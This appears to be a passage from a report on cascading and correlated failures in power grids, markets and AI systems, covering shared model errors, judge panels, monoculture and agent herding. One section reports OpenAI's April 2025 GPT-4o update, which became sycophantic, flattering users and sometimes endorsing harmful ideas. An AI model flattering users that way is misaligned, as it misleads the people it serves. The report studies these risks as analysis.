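| 15:41 | A third touches a tree at 93% of its emergency rating, and smaller lines nearby are failing too. |
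| 16:05:57 | The Sammis-Star line disconnects because of overload. |
| 16:09:06 | Another major line disconnects, and power surges around Lake Erie. |
| 16:13 | More than 508 generating units at 265 power plants are offline. |

The early events were mostly compounding failures, since the alarm failure and the line failures did not cause each other. The three tree contacts shared a cause, because FirstEnergy had let trees grow too tall. There was also some cascading, since each lost line pushed more current through the others, which made them heat up and sag. The Task Force blames the trees for all three contacts but accepts that sagging may have contributed.

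The event was clearly a cascade from 16:05:57, when the Sammis-Star line disconnected even though no tree had touched it. A protective relay, a device that disconnects a line when it detects a short circuit, had responded to very high current and low voltage, which are the same readings a short circuit produces. Over the next five minutes, thirteen other important lines disconnected in the same way. The relays worked as designed and protected their own lines, but each disconnection increased the load on the remaining lines.

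The Task Force concluded that these relays greatly sped up the blackout's spread but did not cause it. One smaller line had carried 160% to 180% of its normal load for 20 minutes before it failed. If the larger lines had stayed connected as long, operators might have had 15 minutes to an hour to respond.

By around 15:46, only cutting off at least 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron could have averted the blackout, and even that might have been too late. That was about 2% of the 61,800 MW of demand the blackout eventually affected. FirstEnergy's operators did not cut anything off. For over an hour they had not realised that their alarms had failed, and they dismissed several telephone warnings as problems on someone else's system.

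The cascade stopped because the surges weakened with distance and denser networks of higher-voltage lines to the south and west absorbed them. Once the north-east had separated from the rest of the eastern grid, no lines remained between the two areas to carry the disturbance further. Most of New England kept its power because it had enough generation to match its own demand.

### The Flash Crash, 6 May 2010

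US share and futures prices fell sharply on the afternoon of 6 May 2010 and recovered most of the loss within minutes. Staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission investigated. Their final findings are dated 30 September 2010, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* page.

They placed the first fault at 2:32 p.m., when an investment firm began to sell about $4.1 billion worth of E-mini contracts, which are futures whose price follows the S&P 500 share index. The firm was selling 75,000 contracts in a market that was already fragile. According to SIFMA's *The 10th Anniversary of the Flash Crash*, the buy orders waiting in the E-mini market had fallen from $6.0 billion to $2.7 billion. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the firm's program set its sales at 9% of the previous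 minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon began to resell them. This raised the trading volume, which let the program sell faster. If each contract it sold changed hands eleven times in the next minute, the program would sell about one more, because 9% of eleven is almost one. R for the program's own sales would then be close to 1.

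Between 2:41 and 2:44 the E-mini price fell 3%. By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold, according to the regulators' findings quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The price fell another 1.7%, and waiting buy orders shrank to $58 million.

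Meanwhile, the fall spread to shares through traders who profit from price gaps between markets. They bought the falling futures and sold the matching shares or funds. As share prices dropped, many trading firms stopped quoting realistic prices. A few shares briefly traded for a penny and others for $100,000.

*The Flash Crash*, a later journal article, recounts that an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds at 2:45:28. Buyers returned after the pause, and the futures price began to recover. Individual shares took longer to recover, and the exchanges later cancelled the trades at the most extreme prices.

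The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), disputed the emphasis on the large sale. It said the 75,000 contracts were genuine hedging and made up only 1.3% of the day's volume and less than 9% of the volume while the firm was selling. According to the trading-education site NexusFi, the market-data firm Nanex instead traces the start of the crash to 2:42:44, when one or more high-frequency firms reached their limits and abruptly sold what they had bought. In 2015 US authorities also charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel, which they said had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty the next year to fraud and to placing orders of this kind.

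The direction of spread is less disputed. The Institute for Financial Markets (IFM, 2011) found that trading volumes suggested futures were driving share prices rather than the reverse. It found no obvious attempt by large traders to squeeze the market from one side.

CME Group's percentages understate the effect of the sale, because much of the volume consisted of the same contracts passing between the same firms. The waiting buy orders are a better comparison. The program sold $1.9 billion of contracts in 13 minutes, and the market had $2.7 billion of buy orders waiting when the sale started, though new ones kept arriving. But the sale probably would not have caused a crash on a calm day, so CME Group is right that it cannot be the whole explanation. Under the counterfactual test, the sale, the shortage of buyers and the rapid reselling could all have been necessary. The five-second pause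 was useful because it did not depend on knowing which of them had started the fall.

### The Iberian blackout, 28 April 2025

The 2003 cascade involved overloaded lines and low voltage, whereas the 2025 blackout in mainland Spain and Portugal involved lightly loaded lines and high voltage. Europe's association of grid operators, ENTSO-E, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate the 2025 blackout. Its *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) found no single root cause.

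Voltage in an alternating-current grid depends partly on reactive power, which moves back and forth without delivering energy to customers. Too much of it raises the voltage. Lightly loaded lines produce more reactive power than they use, so power plants and devices called shunt reactors have to absorb the surplus.

That morning, operators had damped oscillations, or repeated swings in the flow of power, but their measures also reduced the load on the lines, which raised the voltage. They had disconnected some shunt reactors, which lower the voltage, when it was already low, and reconnecting them by hand took time. At 12:32 only about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was in use. Many renewable plants could not adjust the reactive power they absorbed when the voltage changed, and some conventional plants absorbed less than the rules required.

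| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Plants producing 355 MW disconnect in Granada after a transformer trips. |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 MW disconnects in Badajoz. |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 MW disconnects across five provinces. |
| 12:33:19 | The peninsula loses synchronism with the rest of Europe. |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect. |

Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and pushed other plants to their limits. The safety margin was thin because Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt grid to run at up to 435 kilovolts, while generators could disconnect at 435 or 440, according to Meyer-Tien's *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage*. As in Ohio, equipment that protected one part of the grid passed the problem on to the rest. Some plants had also set their protection differently from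 what the rules required.

Automatic systems then cut off customers, the standard defence when a grid is short of power. This did not work because the problem was high voltage, and removing customers lightens the load on the lines, which raises the voltage further. Spain lost 25,638 MW and Portugal 5,900 MW, all of their demand, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. Restoring power took about 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

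The cascade stopped at the French border. A small part of south-west France had a brief disturbance, but the rest of Europe was barely affected. Disconnecting the lines cut Spain and Portugal off from outside support, but it also isolated the fault.

The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) rejects some commentators' claims that the cause was too much renewable energy or too little inertia, the stabilising effect of heavy spinning generators. The panel did find that renewable plants could not help control the voltage, but this was because of the rules for those plants, not the amount of wind or solar power. Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), had earlier concluded that the combined circumstances went far beyond the N−1 standard. That conclusion is compatible with the panel's, but it draws attention away from the slow manual control of the reactors,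 which was Red Eléctrica's own responsibility.

### What a table of correlations leaves out

A portfolio method would represent these events, if at all, as correlations between failures. One problem is that correlation has no direction, so it does not show whether a false stock count led to a bad order or the reverse. An analyst needs to know this to decide where to put a barrier, because checking the count prevents the bad order, while checking the order does not correct the count.

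Analysts also usually estimate correlations from quiet periods. A FirstEnergy vice-president told investigators that three of the four main lines that failed in 2003 had no sustained outages in the previous two and a half years. The fourth had six, all in 2001 and none longer than 34 minutes. If a line has no outages in the data, its variance is zero and its correlation with any other line is undefined. A spreadsheet would show an error or a blank, which an analyst might well replace with zero.

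Correlations can also change abruptly at a threshold. For the five parallel lines at 70 MW, the true correlation between the weekly failures of any two is about 0.08. Two years of records would probably contain only single failures, so the estimated correlation would be close to zero. At 75 MW, all the lines fail whenever one does, and the correlation is 1. An analyst could not learn from the records at 70 MW, however long they ran, that a 7% rise in demand could do this. The analyst would have to know the capacity of each line and what happens to its load when it fails.

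A cautious analyst could assume a high correlation everywhere, which may be good enough for setting reserves. But the resulting figure would be the same whether or not a firm had installed barriers, so it would give managers no reason to pay for them.

### What network models can capture

Defenders of quantitative risk models can reply that analysts who know how a system's parts are connected can simulate how a failure spreads instead of relying on correlations. Grid operators have done this for decades with contingency analysis, in which a computer removes one line or generator at a time from a model of the grid and recalculates the load on everything else.

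The 2003 blackout supports this reply, because the methods were adequate but people either did not use them or applied them to an incomplete model of the grid. Investigators who ran such simulations afterwards found that the grid met the N−1 standard until the first line failed at 15:05, but not after that. They also found that if the generating unit near Cleveland had still been running, the loss of one more line or plant would not have pushed any other line over its emergency limit. FirstEnergy had the tools to discover that afternoon that the grid no longer met the standard, but did not run them. The regional coordinator's software was out of service for much of the time because an analyst had paused its automatic runs to fix a problem and forgot to restart them before going to lunch. Two neighbouring operators ran an analysis that included too few of FirstEnergy's lines to predict the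 overload.

Even with a complete map, operators can't simulate every combination of failures. The computer model of the eastern North American grid contained about 55,000 lines and transformers. Testing the loss of each one takes 55,000 runs, but there are about 1.5 billion pairs and 28 trillion groups of three. Operators have to choose which combinations to test and may miss the one that matters. In 2003, before the rapid cascade began, the grid had already had several more failures than the single one that N−1 testing covers.

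A simulation also covers only the mechanisms its designers included. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* page, the Iberian blackout was the first in continental Europe caused by cascading disconnections and rising voltage. A stress test that removed power plants and checked only for overloaded lines would have missed the rising voltage.

Markets are harder to map than power grids because their connections change from minute to minute. A model of the E-mini market built in the morning would have included $6 billion of buy orders that later disappeared. Traders, unlike power lines, also react to the model's predictions.

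Nagaraj and Lee propose a check for missing connections. A firm estimates its risk twice, once from a detailed map of its agents, permissions and safeguards, and once from a few indicators it can observe, such as the rate of attacks and the number of steps agents take without human review. They prove that the two estimates agree in every situation only if the indicators contain all the information that determines the mapped risk. A persistent gap points to something that one of the estimates omits, such as an unrecorded route between agents. But if both estimates omit the same route, they can agree and both be wrong. The wholesaler could find some of these missing routes by giving its purchasing agent a false stock count in a test system and recording which other agents act differently.

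## Do AI systems fail at the same time?

AI models often make the same mistakes. Researchers usually study this by giving many models the same benchmark, a standard set of test questions, and comparing their answers. The results are good evidence about whether one model can catch another's errors, but much weaker evidence about whether the wholesaler's 100 deployments, which all do different work, would fail in the same week.

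### Matching wrong answers

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of models on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, one from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and the other, HELM, from Stanford University. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option.

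| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong option, average pair | 42% | 60% |
| Same wrong option by chance | 13% | 33% |
| Pairs above the chance rate | 100% | 97.5% |

When two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option more often if they were more accurate models. On HELM, the estimated rate was about 60% for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and about 74% if both were one standard deviation more accurate.

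The chance rates assume that all wrong options are equally likely to be chosen, which is rarely true. Suppose a question has three wrong options, and models that miss it choose them 75%, 15% and 10% of the time. Two models that both miss it and choose independently will pick the same wrong option about 60% of the time (0.75² + 0.15² + 0.10²). One popular wrong option per question could therefore produce the whole HELM result. The match rate also doesn't show how often both models are wrong, which matters more for losses.

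In a third test, 20 models rated how well the résumé fitted the job description in each of 1,800 pairs. Kim and colleagues rated 450 of the pairs themselves and measured how far each model's ratings differed from theirs. For average models from different companies, these differences had a correlation of about 0.65. Part of this could come from the human ratings, because if a person rates a résumé too low, every model's rating will seem too high.

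Kim and colleagues then simulated a job market in which each firm used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the rankings had been independent, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. But all the firms were filling the same job, so perfectly accurate models would have agreed completely and excluded 75%. The simulation shows how strongly the models' rankings agree, but not how many of the exclusions were mistakes.

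### How many votes is a panel worth?

A firm that distrusts one model can ask several and take the majority answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The models averaged 75% accuracy, so if their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 98% of the time. It was actually right 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model, which scored 90.5%. When models failed, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

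The panel's vote beat 11 of its 15 members, so a firm that did not know which model was best at Colombian law would probably have gained from voting.

The variance formula for portfolios shows how much a panel loses through correlation. The average of N votes has variance s²(1/N + (1 − 1/N)r), where r is the correlation between any two voters' errors. The average of n independent votes has variance s²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent votes:

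n = N / (1 + (N − 1)r).

| Number of models | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 9 | 9 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 4.8 | 2.2 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 10 | 5 | 2.3 |

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families. Developers often use such models as judges to grade the output of other models. On one task, the judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. Across 1,000 items, the average correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine judges worth 2.18 independent votes. On RewardBench, where judges pick the better of two responses, the correlation was 0.44 and the nine judges were worth 1.99 votes.

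The panel of nine judges scored 72.0% on the sentence task, compared with 71.8% for its best member. On two similar tasks, it scored 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points lower than its best member. Even on the 319 items where all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

Human panels did better. Kohli estimates that ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes on these tasks, although the estimate treats the people as interchangeable.

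Asking one model many times gives even less protection. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested OpenAI's models by asking each one the same questions 50 times. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a hard science question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time.

The effective number describes how much the average vote varies, but not how often all the judges are wrong together. Kohli's judges had an average error rate of 32% on the sentence task. If judges with that error rate were independent, two would both be wrong on about 10.5% of items, and nine would all be wrong on about 1 in 25,000. Kohli's nine judges were all wrong on 5.1%. A firm that relies on at least one judge objecting needs to measure how often all its judges are wrong together.

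### When every model is wrong

Correlations between pairs of models cannot show how often all the models fail together. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time, and the errors of any two are independent. If all three are independent together, they are all wrong on 12.5% of questions. But the errors of any two are also independent if the number of wrong models is always one or three, with each possible combination equally likely, and all three are then wrong on 25% of questions. If the number is instead always zero or two, again with each combination equally likely, any two are still independent, but all three are never wrong together.

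*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured the all-wrong rate for 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, every model failed on the same 17 of 330 questions, or 5.2%. A Gaussian copula fitted to the errors of every pair of models predicted only 2.3%. A simpler version, with one correlation for all pairs, was accurate for two models but underestimated the rate by a factor of about 2.5 for the full set. The Gaussian copula missed the shared fault in the fleet of 100 deployments because of the same weakness.

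The all-wrong rate limits how accurate a firm can be by choosing among the models' answers. On MATH-500 the limit was 94.8%, compared with 83.6% for the best single model. A selector would gain the full 11 or so points only if it picked a correct answer every time at least one model gave one. Chen tested four automatic selectors on a smaller set of 15 models, and none did meaningfully better than always using the best model.

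Question format strongly affects the all-wrong rate. Chen tested 52 models on 130 multiple-choice science questions and found none that every model missed. When models had to write their own answers to 79 of those questions, all of them failed on 10, or 12.7%. Guessing can explain much of the difference. If 52 models guess at random among four options, the chance that all miss is 0.75⁵², or about 1 in 3 million. Most AI agents do not choose from four options, so multiple-choice tests probably understate how often all models fail on a real task.

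These rates are based on few questions. The 95% range is 3.0% to 8.1% for MATH-500 and 6.2% to 22% for the written science answers. Five language models graded the science answers, so the graders could also have made the same mistakes as each other.

### Why models share errors

Models may share components. Kim and colleagues found that, after allowing for accuracy and other features, two models on the Hugging Face leaderboard matched 7.6 percentage points more often if they had the same base architecture and 6.6 points more often if they came from the same company. On HELM, the same-company increase was only 2.2 points.

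One model may also be a modified version of another. Meta built an image-processing version of Llama 3.2 on top of a Llama 3.1 language model, and when both were wrong, they gave the same answer 97% of the time. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3, but these two gave the same answer more than 99.8% of the time when both were wrong, so a firm would have gained almost no variety by buying both.

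Similar training can have this effect even when systems share no component. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* argues that models trained on similar data with similar techniques share blind spots, even if different companies make them. This claim is plausible but hard to test, because developers of commercial models rarely publish their training data. Kohli's results are consistent with it. In each of the three most correlated pairs of judges, the two models came from different companies. The highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the panel's worth from 2.18 votes to 1.93.

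Manrique and colleagues also found that models grouped by ability instead of by vendor. Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, answered more like Gemini 3.1 Pro than like Claude Sonnet 4.5. But their measure counted agreement on correct answers as well as on errors. Two models that score 90.5% and 86.9% must both be right on at least 77% of the questions, so some of this grouping results from high accuracy alone.

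Finally, firms that buy from the same vendor can make identical errors, no matter how different the other models on the market are.

### Hard questions and faulty ones

Two models can have correlated errors without sharing any flaw, because some questions are harder than others. Suppose half the questions are easy and each model misses 5% of them, while the other half are hard and each misses 55%. Suppose also that the errors are independent within each half. Each model is wrong on 30% of all questions. If their errors were independent across the whole set, both would be wrong on 9% of questions. Instead, both are wrong on 15.25%, which gives a correlation of about 0.3.

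Kim and colleagues allowed for each model's accuracy but not for each question's difficulty. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed data from the same two leaderboards with a method from educational testing that estimates both each model's ability and each question's difficulty. Most of the excess correlation then shrank sharply, and some turned slightly negative. Garg had also worked on the earlier study.

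The correction can also remove too much correlation. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models on HELM, the correlation almost disappeared, although these models probably share designs and training data. Without other models for comparison, the method treated whatever OpenAI's models got wrong as a hard question. Correlation among OpenAI's models reappeared as the researchers added models from other companies. They conclude that they cannot tell from the HELM data whether the models share flaws that question difficulty doesn't explain. On Hugging Face, some shared structure remained, and it matched the models' developers and families more closely than their skill in particular subjects.

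Kohli reached a different result when he measured each item's difficulty by how much the 100 human annotators disagreed on it. He grouped items by difficulty, then shuffled each judge's errors within each group. This reduced the correlation between judges' errors from 0.39 to 0.06. If difficulty explained the correlation, shuffling would have left it unchanged.

The two results are compatible, because a question can be easy for people and hard for every model. Kohli would count a failure on that question as a shared error, while Jo and colleagues would attribute it to the question's difficulty. If a firm uses one model to check another, the check fails either way, but the distinction affects the choice of remedy. When an input is hard for all models, a second vendor will not help, though a person or a fixed rule might.

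Some apparent errors are faults in the test. Manrique and colleagues inspected their ten hardest questions and found one with contradictory figures in an answer option and two that required a document the models had not received. Of the five questions that every model missed, one required a missing document, one was ambiguous and one depended on a disputed legal doctrine. The correct answers to the other two were "both" and "none", which models tended not to choose.

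Faulty answer keys could also help explain why better models seem more alike. If 2% of a benchmark's keys are wrong, they account for about 5% of the errors of a model that scores 60%, but about 20% of the errors of one that scores 90%. Two good models will often both answer such a question correctly, and the benchmark will count this as a shared mistake. There were only 17 questions on MATH-500 that all of Chen's models got wrong, so a few bad keys would change the result noticeably. Faulty keys are less likely to affect Chen's coding test, which used problems certified with reference solutions. All 18 models in that test still failed the same 5 of 63 problems.

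### When variety costs accuracy

A firm that chooses a checker because it is different may get one that is worse. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the trade-off. If two models accept false claims with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the chance that both accept the same false claim is

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose both models accept 10% of false claims. At r = 0.36, both accept the same false claim 4.2% of the time. If a less similar model replaces the second one and r falls to 0.26, the rate drops to 3.3%. But if the replacement accepts 15% of false claims, the rate rises to 4.3%, so using a less similar model no longer helps.

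Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on true and false claims from five datasets. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect from each model's internal activity whether it treated a claim as true. Pairing models from different families rather than the same family lowered the correlation between paired models from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of probe, the correlation also fell, but shared acceptance rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The study compared internal signals, so the effect on written answers could differ.

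They also propose a check that needs no answer key. A tester asks both models whether 61 is smaller than 72 and, separately, whether 61 is larger than 72. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. The check misses cases where both accept the false claim and reject the true one, so it gives only a minimum for the number of shared errors.

Chen's experiments show that combining different models can help when they are similarly accurate. Across all 455 possible trios from a set of 15 models, a majority vote scored on average 10 points below the best member on a hard benchmark and 2 points below on an easier mix, because weaker models outvoted stronger ones. But when Chen chose models of similar accuracy, three different models beat three answers from the best one by an average of 2.7 points. On MATH-500, where different models' errors were more strongly correlated, the gain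 was 2 points and could have been due to chance. The wholesaler should therefore first find models that are good enough at the task, then choose the least similar among them.

### A better algorithm can make everyone worse off

An industry can lose from using the same algorithm, which researchers call algorithmic monoculture, even when the algorithm works as intended. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own staff or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

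Their theorem has two conditions. First, when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice in either ranking must still be better, on average, than its second choice. Second, the firm that hires second must do better, on average, if the firm before it used a less accurate ranking. Under these conditions, for any level of staff accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm does better by using, whatever the other does, even though the two firms would hire better people in total if both relied on their staff.

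For example, suppose three candidates are worth 100, 50 and 0 to either firm. Staff rank the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. Both sets of rankings follow the Mallows model, in which a ranking is less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order. The table shows the average value of the candidate each firm hires.

| | Other firm uses staff | Other firm uses the algorithm |
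|---|---|---|
| Firm uses staff | 62.1 | 61.4 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 63.8 | 61.8 |

Each firm gains by switching from staff to the algorithm, from 62.1 to 63.8 if its rival still uses staff and from 61.4 to 61.8 if its rival has already switched. But once both have switched, each gets 61.8, less than the 62.1 it got when both used staff. If the algorithm underrates the best candidate, both firms may miss that person, whereas separate rankings give the second firm an independent chance to notice the mistake.

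The proof uses the same logic, starting with an algorithm just accurate enough that a firm whose rival uses it would do equally well on average with the algorithm or with staff. By the second condition, the firm does worse in either case than if both firms used staff. If the algorithm is slightly more accurate, each firm does strictly better by switching to it, but their combined result is still worse than if both used staff.

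The loss is usually small in the published examples, at about 0.5% in the table, about 4% in one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples and about 0.2% in another with three firms. Under Plackett–Luce, another common ranking model, sharing an algorithm has no effect, so firms should use the most accurate ranking. The loss also disappears if the algorithm is accurate enough.

Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, prove a limit on how much total hiring quality is lost when each firm follows its own interest, for any number of firms and algorithms. If no candidate has negative value and rankings are more likely to order any two candidates correctly than incorrectly, the best possible total is at most twice what the firms achieve. Kleinberg et al. describe this as reassuring, although it still allows a loss of up to half. The limit applies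 to average quality, so it does not rule out a rare year in which the shared algorithm fails everyone.

### One update for many users

Benchmarks are poor evidence about years like that. Kohli's correlation of 0.39 describes nine models that answer the same question. The wholesaler's deployments handle different inputs, and a hard invoice does not make a stock count harder, so the figure does not belong in the variance formula for its fleet. The correlation between the deployments' yearly failures depends more on events such as updates, outages and attacks. A benchmark that tests one version of each model once cannot record such events, and it does not measure what an error costs.

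OpenAI caused one such event in April 2025. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, the company released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it sought users' approval through flattery and agreement, and it sometimes endorsed harmful ideas. Within days, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* announced that the company had replaced the update with an earlier version. A copy on the company's forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributes the behaviour to too much emphasis on short-term user feedback.

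These were compounding failures because they shared a cause, and one person's flattering conversation did not lead to another's. If a firm had used a second copy of the updated model to check the first, both would probably have had the same fault. Insurers worry about such events because many customers could claim at once.

The case is weaker evidence about the size of losses, because excessive flattery does not halt a business the way a crash does, and its cost is hard to measure. Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025) reports that users soon noticed the change. An update that made a model misread one type of contract could go unnoticed for much longer. On the other hand, OpenAI could restore the earlier version centrally, without the manual repairs that followed the CrowdStrike update.

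## Do failures spread from one AI system to another?

Models can make the same mistake without contact, so a shared error is not evidence that one agent passed it to another. To detect spread, researchers have to compare agents that can see each other's choices with otherwise identical agents that cannot. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison with 13 models and 168,480 agents.

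### A music chart for AI agents

They adapted Music Lab, an experiment that Salganik, Dodds and Watts published in 2006. It placed people in parallel copies of an online music market, called worlds, that offered the same 48 unfamiliar songs. In most worlds, people could see how often earlier participants had downloaded each song.

Hashemi and colleagues used the titles and lyrics of 48 newly generated songs, which no model was likely to know from training. Each agent received a persona with an age, gender, country and favourite genres. It picked four titles, read their lyrics and decided whether to recommend each song. The agents acted one after another. Each model had 17 worlds, all starting from zero.

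| Condition | Worlds per model | Agents per world | What each agent saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | 1,440 | Titles in random order |
| Weak influence | 8 | 720 | Titles in random order, with the number of earlier recommendations |
| Strong influence | 8 | 720 | The same numbers, with the most recommended titles first |

The main measure, Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, shows how far choices under influence moved away from independent ones. A song's share is its fraction of all recommendations in a world. If song i has a share pᵢ in an influence world and qᵢ in the independent world, then

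divergence = sum over all songs of pᵢ × ln(pᵢ/qᵢ).

This is zero if all the shares match. The other measure, unpredictability, is the average difference in a song's share between two influence worlds, taken over all songs and all pairs of these worlds.

Suppose three songs have shares of 50%, 30% and 20% in the independent world and 80%, 10% and 10% in an influence world. The divergence is about 0.20. If a second influence world ends the same way, unpredictability is zero, because visible counts changed the outcome in the same way both times. If the second world ends with 10%, 80% and 10%, unpredictability is about 47 percentage points, and early chance probably decided which song won.

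This design separates spread from a shared cause. Any taste that agents share because they run on the same model also appears in the independent world. If parallel worlds differ by more than ordinary chance, the agents must have responded to earlier agents' choices.

All 13 models moved away from their independent judgments under both weak and strong influence. Their average KL divergence was roughly nine times that of people under weak influence and roughly four times under strong influence. The ratio fell because people's herding rose more steeply than the models' when popular songs came first. KL divergence grows roughly with the square of small changes in share, so nine times the divergence could mean that shares moved only about three times as far.

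The gap in unpredictability was smaller. The five reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, were on average only modestly less predictable than people. The other eight models were more than twice as unpredictable as people. Early choices had lasting effects in nearly every model. For all 13 models under strong influence, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its share in the independent world did.

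More capable models herded less. The rank correlation between a model's score on a general ability index and its divergence from people was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence, though the weaker correlation narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051). Under strong influence, GPT-5 nearly matched people, while the small model Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as far. Hashemi and colleagues expect newer models to herd less on simple tasks like this one, but warn that harder tasks, incentives and direct pressure from other agents could increase herding.

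A cascade that starts badly can still correct itself if later choices move back towards independent judgment. To check for this, the researchers split each world's recommendations into an earlier and a later half. In 15 of the 16 human influence worlds, the later half matched the independent ranking more closely than the earlier half did. Among the models, the match improved in some worlds and worsened in others, and the average change was close to zero under strong influence, though longer runs might have shown some correction.

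The comparison with people is rough because the tasks differed. People listened to real songs by unknown bands, sampled as many as they liked and chose which to download, whereas agents read lyrics and made recommendations. Under weak influence, people also saw the songs in a grid instead of a list. Agents could pick only four titles, and letting them pick twelve reduced divergence and unpredictability. Comparisons between models are more reliable because every model had the same songs and instructions.

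### Herding in markets

An agent choosing among 48 unfamiliar titles has little information about them besides their popularity. Economists more often study herding among people who each have some private information.

Suppose people in a queue choose between two options, and each has a private signal that is right 70% of the time. Everyone can see the choices made before theirs. If the first two people choose the same option, a third person with the opposite signal faces two signals against one and should follow them. So should everyone after that, and their choices add no new information. If the first two disagree, their choices cancel out and the next two people start afresh. The first pair to agree is wrong with probability

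0.3² / (0.3² + 0.7²) ≈ 16%,

so about 16% of queues end up following the wrong choice, however long they are. A majority vote of 101 people who used only their own signals would be wrong less than once in 50,000 votes.

Nagaraj and Lee describe an experiment in which Hansen and Lee (2025) gave language models a herding task that finance professionals had done earlier. The models followed their own signal 61% to 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. Cascades appeared in 0% to 9% of the models' decisions and about 20% of the professionals'. When the instructions told the models to maximise profit, they began to join profitable cascades but also joined more unprofitable ones. An operator can therefore change how much models herd by changing their instructions.

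*LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found a similar pattern in a simulated market where human traders usually create price bubbles. Most of the models kept prices close to the asset's underlying value. Their final portfolios also varied less in value than people's, which suggests less variety in their strategies. A flaw in a shared strategy could therefore hurt many models at once, even if none copied another.

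Other evidence points towards more herding. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of AI trading agents, cites an experiment in which models copied analysts' ratings that appeared in their context. The survey concludes that nobody has tested which behaviour dominates in live markets.

These results may differ because the agents in Hansen and Lee's experiment had a signal of their own with stated odds, which gave them a reason to resist the crowd, while the song agents had no such signal. If so, agents are most likely to follow each other when they have no independent way to judge.

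### False claims passed along a chain

An agent that receives another's report can correct its errors, repeat them or make them worse. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) measured how often each happens to hallucinations, plausible statements without factual support. One agent wrote about a topic such as photosynthesis or the Roman Empire. Each later agent read the original prompt and all the earlier answers, then wrote a new version. The researchers split every answer into single claims and scored them from 0 (least hallucination) to 1 (most), using reference facts and a language model as judge.

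The study's design includes chains of five and seven agents, but the paper reports results only for 250 chains of two agents and 250 of three.

| Chain | Hallucination score, first agent | Hallucination score, last agent | Accuracy, first agent | Accuracy, last agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 0.413 | 0.345 | 79.5% | 79.0% |
| Three agents | 0.422 | 0.272 | 78.9% | 76.9% |

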